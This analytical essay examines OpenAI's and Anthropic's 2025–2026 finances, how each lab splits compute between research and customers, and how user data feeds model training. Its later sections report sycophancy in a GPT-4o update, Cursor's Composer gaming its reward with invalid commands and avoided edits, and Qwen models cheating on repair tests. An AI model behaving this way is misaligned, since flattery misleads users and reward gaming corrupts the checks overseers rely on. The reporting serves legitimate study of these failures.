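OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft with the regulator but has not published an S-1, so its figures come from leaks and investor presentations. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from audited 2025 accounts that Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue that year and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

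OpenAI's operating loss grew slightly in the third quarter of 2026 but shrank relative to its revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relays The Information's account of an investor presentation, reports that revenue rose by about half to $10 billion, while the operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, down from $2.60 in 2025, while Anthropic spent $1.03.

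OpenAI's sales then stopped growing. People familiar with the matter put its run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI calculates its run rate much as Anthropic does, from subscriptions and recent usage. Reuters could not verify the shortfall, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, but Reuters' own source had given the same $50 billion figure for September.

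In late September, Axios reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in a November interview that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of the third quarter. Her figure is more credible because it comes from a named executive and fits the quarterly revenue better. A run rate of $70 billion would mean about $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. Monthly revenue would have had to fall below its second-quarter average of about $2.2 billion and then nearly triple. A run rate of $50 billion would mean about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in the two earlier months, which is an ordinary path for a fast-growing company.

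Differences in accounting make it harder to compare the two companies' sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned in June that Anthropic reports some revenue gross where its rivals report it net. Gross revenue includes the reseller's share of a customer's payment, which net revenue excludes. This can make Anthropic's sales look larger than OpenAI's would for the same business. The operating loss should be the same either way, because gross reporting also counts the reseller's share as a cost.

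OpenAI's use of cash shows most clearly how much it depends on investors. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish article relaying The Information, reports that OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion in cash this year, about 80 percent more than it forecast in February, and expects revenue of about $35 billion. If its revenue roughly equals the cash it receives from customers, OpenAI would be spending about $80 billion, with about 56 cents of every dollar coming from new or earlier investments.

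### Paying for compute and persuading investors

Altman defended Sora by saying it might earn some money for compute, which would make revenue a direct source of funding. In Popst's account, revenue instead helps labs raise much larger sums from investors. The two accounts predict that labs will keep different products.

Let a product bring in revenue R in a year and cost C to run. If the lab can use only the product's own earnings, the product contributes R − C to training, so it helps only when R is larger than C. Now suppose that investors value the lab at m times its annual revenue, and that the lab sells a fraction s of itself that year. The product also raises the price of those shares, and its total contribution is

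R − C + s × m × R.

Anthropic's share sale in November gives an idea of how large the last term is. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, for a total of $107.3 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, not counting shares it might still have to issue.

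Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October. On that estimate, m was about 14 and s a little under a tenth, so s × m was about 1.3. If investors had valued every dollar of revenue equally, a product with $1 billion in annual sales would have raised the proceeds by $1.3 billion. Even if the product cost $2 billion to run, its sales and the extra proceeds would have left Anthropic $0.3 billion ahead that year.

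The example assumes that investors ignore the product's costs, which careful investors would not do. The gain also comes only when the lab sells shares, while the losses recur every year. But the example explains how a lab could keep a loss-making product to fund training. If a product could fund training only by paying for it directly, the lab should close any product that loses money, unless it expects the product to become profitable or has another use for it.

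Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers paid directly for most of the work it has done this year. Revenue over the nine months was $33.2 billion and operating costs were $34.5 billion, so revenue covered about 96 percent of costs. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion net of its investors' money in five years. Earlier, it relied on investors far more, as its 2025 compute costs show.

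Anthropic's next plans depend much more on investors. The $107.3 billion it raised in November is more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. It has committed to spend about $895 billion over many years, almost all of it on compute, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, that year's payments would take up nearly all of its revenue, and Anthropic would have to draw on its reserves for salaries and other expenses.

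Some of the November money may also depend less on Anthropic's sales than the total suggests. The six companies in the private placement include chipmakers and cloud providers, which, unlike ordinary shareholders, can expect some of their investment to come back as orders.

OpenAI relies on investors to fund both its current spending and its future growth. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so its losses are not an immediate threat. But the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking, and that investors were more worried about its finances. NTV reports that OpenAI has so far raised $11 billion of the $20 billion it wants in that round.

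This is what one would expect if revenue works as a signal to investors, although the market had also become more nervous about AI companies in general. The valuations also support this explanation. The latest round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its run rate. By 3 December Anthropic's shares were 45 percent above their offer price, valuing it at about 20 times its estimated run rate. Investors were therefore paying at least as much for a dollar of OpenAI's sales as for a dollar of Anthropic's, even though OpenAI was losing more than a dollar on each dollar of sales. They seem to care more about revenue and its prospects than about current profit, as Popst argued.

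Investors have sometimes funded labs with no revenue. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had no product. But that was less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in November 2026, and it would pay for about nine days of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate. A persuasive research plan may be enough to raise $1 billion but not $100 billion.

None of this requires anyone at the labs to expect AGI soon. A lab that saw itself as an ordinary software company would still have to spend heavily on training, because its customers would leave for a better or cheaper model. Sacra reports that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed OpenAI's recent slowdown largely to the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2, after GPT-6 had brought a surge in sales.

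The accounts are therefore evidence against only one version of the disbelief reading, in which a lab has given up on building better models and is collecting what profit it can. They do not show whether a lab trains models to reach AGI or to keep its customers.

### The Brockman memo

On 3 December 2026, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, sent staff a memo about preparing to become a public company. Mint, relaying CNBC's account, reports that he called top-line revenue "our most important business metric". Until then, OpenAI's main measure had been its number of weekly users. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman now described such figures as "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". As an example, he compared spending the same amount on marketing or compute in two regions, one of which would bring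 in more users and the other more expected revenue. He said OpenAI should choose the region with more expected revenue, other things being equal.

Brockman told staff to aim for "time-discounted revenue", in which money expected later counts for less than the same amount now. At a yearly discount rate r, a payment of $100 in t years is worth 100 / (1 + r)^t dollars today.

The discount rate can change which of two projects is worth more. Suppose one will bring in $100 in six months and the other $200 in two years. At a rate of 10 percent, they are worth about $95 and $165 today, so the slower project is better. At 100 percent, they are worth about $71 and $50, so the faster one is better. Brockman's instructions suggest a high rate, since he wrote that most projects should have a horizon of about six months because "two years is an eternity in AI". *OpenAI筹备IPO* (凤凰网, 2026) gives a fuller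 text in Chinese, in which he added that this was especially true of the next two years.

A company might have a high rate because it thinks AGI is near or because it is under financial pressure. If AI is about to change the economy, a product designed to earn money in 2029 may be obsolete before it earns anything, while money that arrives now can still pay for the decisive research. But a company worried about a share sale in 2027 would also want revenue early, whatever it thought about AGI. Brockman wrote the memo while sales were below target, so financial pressure is enough to explain the high rate. His remark about the next two years is slight evidence that he also expects unusually fast progress.

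The memo more directly supports the view that products help fund frontier training. Brockman wrote that revenue "helps pay for the research and compute" that make new capabilities cheaper and more widely available, and he used this to justify building some capabilities first for people and companies that can pay. OpenAI will keep ChatGPT's free and cheaper versions, with advertising to help support them. He also said that keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier would be its most sustained investment, alongside longer projects such as using AI to develop drugs.

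Other passages fit less well with the view that revenue is meant to fund research. Brockman wrote that the more efficiently OpenAI used compute, the more of it could go to "revenue-generating purposes". If revenue existed only to pay for research, one might expect the saved compute to go to research. He also told staff that frontier models would be the most important basis of revenue over the next two years, whereas in 2019 he had defended licensing OpenAI's technology as a way to pay for AGI. Both can be true, but the claim about revenue gives staff no reason to prefer research over a product that earns as much.

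The occasion may explain some of this, because Brockman was preparing employees for a share sale and could reasonably have expected investors to read a memo sent to the whole company. CNBC and Bloomberg had both seen it by the next day. A memo about business metrics is also unlikely to give a full account of the company's aims.

### When revenue becomes the aim

The memo makes an older objection to the view that products fund research more pressing. A lab that starts selling products to pay for research may come to pursue revenue for its own sake, without anyone deciding to give up on AGI. It hires salespeople, advertising managers and product teams, and judges them by the revenue they bring in. Its investors have valued it on the expectation of rapid growth. A project that increases revenue is then easy to approve, even if nobody can say what it adds to training.

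If this is right, the need for funding explains a lab's first product better than its later ones. OpenAI had nothing else to sell when it opened its API in 2020. Advertising in ChatGPT, by contrast, has reached a run rate of $3 billion, while OpenAI is using up $45 billion in cash this year. Even if the advertising had no costs, it would cover only about a fifteenth of that amount.

The tenth product helps fund training only if it lets OpenAI raise extra money, and OpenAI spends that money on training and gains more from it than it loses by diverting chips and staff to the product. Under the investor mechanism, the product could help raise the money. At 25 times revenue, $3 billion in annual sales might add $75 billion to OpenAI's valuation, and OpenAI can sell shares at the higher price. But a higher valuation isn't enough to justify the product, because the same argument would justify almost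 any product with growing sales. The added value belongs to all the shareholders, and OpenAI can spend only what it raises by selling new shares.

Brockman seems to have been aware of the danger. He told staff in a memo to accept the pressures that come with running a disciplined business but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission". That instruction is hard to enforce when he also told everyone, in the same memo, to consider revenue before starting a project.

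Anthropic has more formal protection from its shareholders. According to The Tech Portal, its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But Anthropic will need high sales to meet its compute commitments. The S-1 contains a small example of how hard it can be to give up revenue. The Indian Express reports that 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss for the period. Anthropic said it continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates, before restricting or blocking their access.

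The objection is more convincing for OpenAI, where revenue covers less than half of costs and managers have made revenue the main measure of success. But this does not show that OpenAI's leaders have stopped expecting AGI soon, since selling whatever brings in money reveals little about a company's forecasts. The objection would matter more if OpenAI were also moving compute from research to products that do not pay for themselves.

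## How labs divide compute between research and customers

OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to use more of their compute for research than for customers. Customers' share seems to have grown at OpenAI in 2025 and shrunk at Anthropic in the year to mid-2026. But both companies at least doubled their spending on research compute over those periods.

How a lab divides its compute is a better test of what it believes than whether it sells products. Almost any lab would sell something, but when chips are scarce, those used to serve customers are unavailable for research. On an early 2026 panel summarised in Digital Watch Observatory's *Building AI for the Long Term*, Friar called compute capacity OpenAI's binding constraint. Anthropic's S-1, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all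 workloads" and says customers have consistently wanted more than the company could supply.

If the disbelief reading is right, customers should get a growing share of compute, and research compute should level off. If the funding reading is right, research should keep a large share, and customers should pay more than it costs to serve them. Company-wide totals cannot test the data and hedging readings, because those predictions are about individual products.

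### OpenAI in 2024

The best-known estimate of this split covers 2024, not current spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. R&D took about 74 percent of the combined amount.

The totals came from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute whose full cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years and counted the full $2 billion. The assumption makes little difference, since research would be 69 percent of the total if Epoch had counted only $1 billion and 80 percent if it had assumed four years.

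Epoch also estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The low ends of all three ranges give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion. For other models, it estimated the number of arithmetic operations in the run and converted that into a cost. In a later article, Epoch estimated that all the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending. The rest went to scaling experiments, producing artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

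The investor documents used projections for the last quarter of 2024. They also presumably left out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. If that spending had equaled OpenAI's own inference bill, research would still have taken 58 percent of the combined total.

A more serious limitation is that R&D covers more than work towards AGI. Epoch's calculation counts training Sora Turbo, an entertainment product that generates video, as R&D. Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train it is also uncertain, with the top of the range a hundred times the bottom.

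### OpenAI in 2025

Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 and breaks them down in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times confirmed the figures with people familiar with the matter, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
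| Revenue | $3.70bn | $13.07bn |
| Research and development | $7.81bn | $19.18bn |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65bn | $7.50bn |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11bn | $5.73bn |
| General and administrative | $0.91bn | $1.57bn |

A lab's cost of revenue is what it spends to deliver what it sells, which is mostly inference. R&D spending was 2.9 times cost of revenue in 2024 and 2.6 times in 2025. R&D spending also includes researchers' pay, so these ratios overstate research's share of compute.

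OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are a closer guide to compute. Of the $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, $10.59 billion (about 62 percent) was for R&D, which Zitron believes most likely means training, and $6.05 billion was for cost of revenue. The R&D payments exceeded the roughly $9 billion that Epoch AI had cited as the projection for R&D compute that year.

The 62 percent figure for research is less certain because Zitron does not report where OpenAI records the cost of serving ChatGPT's free users. TechSpot reports that only about 50 million of more than 900 million weekly users paid for a subscription. If OpenAI counts much of the cost of serving the others as R&D, research's true share is lower.

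The accounts also show that customers contributed little directly to research. OpenAI's sales covered the cost of revenue, including the chips that served customers, and left $5.57 billion. The company spent slightly more than that on sales and marketing, so investors in effect paid for nearly all the research. The same was true in 2024.

### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, so serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its $8.95 billion compute bill, compared with at most 44 percent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from at least $1.20 billion, or about 51 percent, a year earlier.

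Customers' share of compute fell even though sales grew, mainly because serving them became much cheaper. In early 2025 Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving customers for each dollar they paid, and a year later it spent 15 cents. Tom's Hardware notes that the chip shortage may also have held serving costs down, because Anthropic couldn't serve everyone who wanted to buy.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and kept about $4.50 of that after paying for serving, partners' fees and marketing. Because it had unmet demand, it could presumably have earned more by moving chips from research to customers, as a company that cared only about this year's profit would have done.

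These are averages, and the customers Anthropic turned away might have paid less than the ones it served. Its choice to use the compute for research shows that it expects a large return from better models, but that return could come from AGI or from next year's Claude selling better. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. This is much closer to AGI than ordinary product development is. But he also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, so a company worried only about competition would have a reason to do the same research.

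The effect of serving more customers also depends on how soon the revenue can buy chips. Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If new chips take that long to arrive, a lab that expects AGI within a year should keep its present chips on research, because chips bought with the extra revenue would arrive too late to help. A lab that expects AGI in four years might do better to serve customers now and buy more chips with the revenue. Giving customers a large share of compute is therefore stronger evidence that a lab doesn't expect AGI within a year than that it doesn't expect AGI within five years. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that labs can get some chips sooner, at a higher price.

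### Share and amount

Research's share of a lab's compute can fall even as the amount it gets grows. Suppose a lab has 100 chips and uses 70 for research and 30 for customers. A year later it has 400 chips and divides them equally. The share for research has fallen from 70 percent to 50 percent, but research now has 200 chips, nearly three times as many as before. If customers' payments covered the cost of the extra chips they use, serving them has taken nothing from research.

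Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. The table gives the estimates for both labs. Anthropic's research figures are minimums and include its own use of Claude.

| Lab and period | Research compute | All compute counted | Research share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn | $6.8bn | 74% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6bn | $17.2bn | 62% | Payments to Microsoft |
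| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2bn | $2.3bn | 51% | S-1 and Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.9bn | $8.9bn | 66% | S-1 and Tom's Hardware's estimate |

The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research fell by about a sixth, but its total compute spending grew about two and a half times, so its research compute roughly doubled. The two OpenAI rows come from different kinds of evidence, which may explain some of the fall in share, but the growth in research compute is too large to explain that way. The full accounts, which measure both years the same way, also show R&D spending rising about two and a half times.

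The amount of compute a lab uses for research limits how many experiments it can run, and so how quickly it could reach AGI. How the lab divides additional compute is better evidence of its priorities. About 54 cents of each extra dollar OpenAI spent on compute in 2025 went to research, compared with at least 71 cents at Anthropic in the year to mid-2026.

A sceptic could reasonably take this as a sign that OpenAI gives customers more weight than Anthropic does, but it is not a sign that OpenAI was winding down research. If the companies didn't believe AGI was close, we would expect them to move chips from research to customers, but neither company cut the number of chips it used for research.

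### Where research and customer use overlap

Labs' research spending also produces their next products, which makes it weaker evidence that they believe in AGI. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study by its own economists, found that business users sent 3.5 times as many weekly requests to its frontier reasoning models in late November as in late April, but only 1.4 times as many to all models combined. Across 19 types of department, usage tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on a test of work tasks, although the correlation was modest (0.34). This demand gives even a lab with no interest in AGI a reason to build better models.

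Running a model, known as inference, can also be part of research. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, relays OpenAI's report that its AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. An agent writing code for an experiment uses inference without serving a customer, so counting all inference as commercial would underestimate the compute used for research. Anthropic's figures could overestimate it, because the research estimate includes all use of Claude by the company's own staff, whatever their jobs.

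Some chips may be of little use for research. Training a large model requires thousands of fast chips working closely together, while an older or more isolated group of chips can still run models for customers. Using such chips for customers takes very little away from research, so it reveals little about a lab's priorities. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but does not disclose how much of each it has. Anthropic describes its compute as a single shared resource, which suggests that it can move much of its work between these chips, but the exact share is unclear.

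The accounts also measure compute in dollars rather than chips. If the older chips that serve customers are cheaper per hour, serving customers uses a larger share of the chips than of the spending.

Customer demand also rises and falls during the day. Suppose a lab has 100 chips, and customers need 80 for half the day and 20 for the other half. If research gets whatever is left, it will average 50 chips. The accounts would show an equal division even though the lab always puts customers first. A better test would be which work the lab interrupts when it runs short of chips, but neither company's accounts show that.

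Closing a product doesn't necessarily free compute for research. OpenAI shut Sora partly to save compute, but Axios reports that Fidji Simo, its head of applications, had told staff the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. OpenAI may therefore have used some of Sora's chips to serve other customers.

### What a slowdown would save

OpenAI has not published how it divides its compute between research and customers in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft about 46 cents in cost of revenue for every dollar of sales. At that rate, its expected 2026 revenue of about $35 billion would require about $16 billion of compute for customers, leaving about two-thirds of the $50 billion for other uses. Customers would use more than half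 of the compute budget only if the rate had risen above 71 cents. This estimate is rough because Microsoft is not OpenAI's only supplier and actual spending may differ from the commitment.

聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, which paraphrases Friar in Chinese, reports that she told an Axios event in San Francisco on 3 December 2026 that slowing the development of the most advanced models would save little in computing costs. She reportedly added that OpenAI was still investing in models that handle images as well as text. Yet if research takes anything like two-thirds of compute, slowing it ought to save a great deal.

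She may have been using "most advanced models" narrowly. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so a lab could postpone its largest model and keep most of its experiments going. Postponing a model also might not lower OpenAI's bill, because it could move the chips to other research or to customers, or have to pay for them even if they sat unused. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic largely has to pay its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

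If Friar meant that the most advanced models use only a small part of OpenAI's compute, her remark gives sceptics some support, because it suggests that much of the research budget goes to less ambitious work. If she meant that OpenAI has already committed to paying for the chips, her remark isn't evidence of the company's priorities. In September, when several AI leaders were calling for a slowdown, she had said OpenAI would choose its next steps by their return on investment even if the technology had to develop more slowly, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场*. Whichever she meant, OpenAI would keep buying nearly as much compute without its most advanced work, so the size of its compute bill is poor evidence that it expects AGI soon.

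## What customers' use of products contributes to training

A lab that uses chips to serve customers may gain training data as well as revenue. Published results show that this works, most clearly in coding tools, where companies have improved their models using people's corrections and the suggestions they rejected. But the improvements are narrow, and some of the best evidence comes from companies' own engineers instead of customers. Anthropic's terms also appear to keep most of its paying customers' data out of training. Collecting data is a reason to have users, but it can't explain most of what the labs sell.

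### How use becomes training material

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The lab then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of good answers, and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several signals the company considers for ChatGPT, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

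Customers can contribute at each of these later stages. Their requests show what people want from a model, and their conversations can become examples for fine-tuning. Labs can use customers' ratings of answers, or their choices between two answers, to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer and can score answers nobody has read. Users of coding tools also give feedback without meaning to when they keep a suggested edit, delete it or run tests that it fails.

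Customers' use also shows developers where a model goes wrong, even if no customer's words enter the training data. OpenAI wrote that its own tests won't catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. It had also learned that many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier, and it planned to give such requests more weight in its safety work.

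### InstructGPT

OpenAI documented an early version of this process eight months before it released ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, to follow instructions instead. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked alternative answers for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, they trained GPT-3 on 31,000 more prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

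The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the full-size GPT-3.

Customers supplied most of the prompts in this experiment, and the contractors supplied the answers and rankings. The prompts came mainly from the Playground, a web page where people could try OpenAI's models. A recurring notice told users that OpenAI might train on what they typed. OpenAI did not use data from customers who had built its API into their own products.

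The prompts were valuable because they showed what people wanted. Nearly half were requests to generate text, such as a story. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks and compared the resulting models with one trained only on the contractors' example answers. The models trained on public tasks won 27 and 30 percent of these comparisons. The contractors' answers may explain part of the gap, since they differed from the public ones in more than subject matter.

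OpenAI could not have collected all of this data before it had a usable product. People rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT. But the later datasets held only tens of thousands of prompts, with a limit of 200 per user, so a modest test site was enough to collect them.

### Coding tools that learn from their users

Recent coding tools use customers' reactions as well as their requests. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept. In their simplified example, the model receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user has a probability p of accepting, the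 expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it estimates a better than 25% chance of success. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about the same number from each (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain therefore came from interrupting people less often, which improves the editor but is not much of a step towards AGI.

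Cursor then applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it for new faults and releases it. The gains were modest for so much use. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

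The Chinese company Tencent reported a larger effect. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually wrote. Their system recorded the code before and after the cursor and, once the programmer had moved on, used whatever then filled the gap as the correct answer. Another model shortened this to the length of one suggestion, and filters removed faulty code and personal information.

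As the team refined these steps over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among users outside Tencent it rose from 25.0 to 37.6 percent, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's staff.

The main training set contained only 50,000 examples. Tencent Cloud had over 10,000 daily users who each sent an average of 273 requests, or more than 2.7 million a day in total. The training set was therefore less than 2 percent of the size of one day's requests, although many requests would not have yielded a usable example. A ten-point gain did not require a mass-market product. More users would still help, since results in a separate test on the programming language Python were still improving at 200,000 examples.

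In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's AI models, tried to learn from what users say. It collected 125,528 sessions in which senior Alibaba engineers worked with a coding assistant, and a model classified the engineers' replies. "No, revert it" counted as rejection, while accepting the work and moving on to a new request counted as implicit approval. Excluding opening requests, 20.0 percent of replies were negative, 3.5 percent were positive and the rest were neutral.

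The researchers trained one model to imitate all the assistant's responses equally. They trained another to make approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The second model solved 59.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software faults, compared with 54.2 percent for the first. On an internal test, the second model scored 28.1 percent and the first 14.8 percent. Discarding the rejected responses made results worse, because even failed attempts contained useful code and reasoning.

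These results confirm one prediction of the data reading, that models measurably improve through use. But the Tencent and Alibaba examples came from staff rather than customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also have engineers who use their own models every day, so they could collect some of this data without selling anything.

Customers do bring a wider range of problems. Dong and colleagues argue that as the underlying models become more alike, the advantage will go to companies whose products are used for unusual professional tasks that are missing from the public internet. Their team builds such a product, and experience so far gives some reason to doubt the forecast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel observes that earlier advantages of this kind, including data from chatbot users, did very little to reduce competition between labs. ChatGPT's huge audience has not stopped companies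 from moving work between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which customers' data labs can use

If customers' use supplies valuable training data, labs should seek the right to train on it, as Anthropic did in August 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users the choice to help improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change less favorably, noting that Anthropic had previously trained on people's conversations only if they turned a setting on, but would now do so unless they turned it off. Anthropic would also keep participants' data for five years instead of 30 days.

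The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor, Tencent and Alibaba all found this kind of data useful, so the new terms fit the data reading well. The inclusion of free users fits it too, since they pay no subscription but can still supply data, although some will later pay.

However, the new terms did not apply to Anthropic's business, government and education services or to its API, including API access through Amazon or Google. Usage fees bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. If nearly all of those fees come from the API and business accounts, and the exclusions still apply, then at most about a fifth of revenue comes from customers whose sessions Anthropic may use for training by default. Anthropic may still learn from the other customers' complaints, but training data can't be its main reason for selling to them.

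### When users' approval misleads

Even when a lab has permission to use people's ratings, training on them may lead a model to behave badly. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, far more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

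The update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released it. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

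*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar problem with "love" reactions to a chatbot's answers. A reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave these reactions across ten earlier updates. But a lab that relied on this reward model alone would have rewarded little besides a positive tone.

Coding tools have a better measure of success, but models can exploit that as well. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward. They argue that such exploits are easier to catch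 in live use than in simulations, because real users object when their work doesn't get done.

Training on customers' approval can bring a model only so far towards AGI, because customers can't reliably judge difficult work. Most people can tell whether an answer is pleasant, and a programmer can often tell whether code works, but far fewer people can tell whether a new proof or medical theory is right. As models take on harder work, labs will need other ways to check it.

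### Tasks built for training

Labs already do most of this checking with tasks they build or buy. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called training on automatically checkable rewards the major new training stage of that year. The model attempts mathematical problems or programming puzzles and a program checks the result, so no customer needs to take part. The Qwen Team wrote in 2026 that the vast majority of training for agents still relied on purpose-built tests, and Jackson and colleagues describe simulated programming environments as the primary way to train models like Composer.

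The Qwen Team builds such tasks from public records of past software repairs. It restores a program to its state before a repair and asks the model to fix it. The tests must fail on the broken program and pass on the repaired one. This method can produce many tasks, but models find ways to cheat, such as looking up the original repair. In the team's experiments, cheating produced passing results on 28.6 percent of tasks. Adding quality checks and monitoring cut that to 0.6 percent.

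Customers' data helps train models on what simulations leave out. Cursor's engineers point out that a simulated computer is much easier to build than a simulated person who gives vague instructions and changes them later. The Qwen Team found that researchers rewrite or discard real tasks to suit automatic tests, so training tasks become less like ordinary work.

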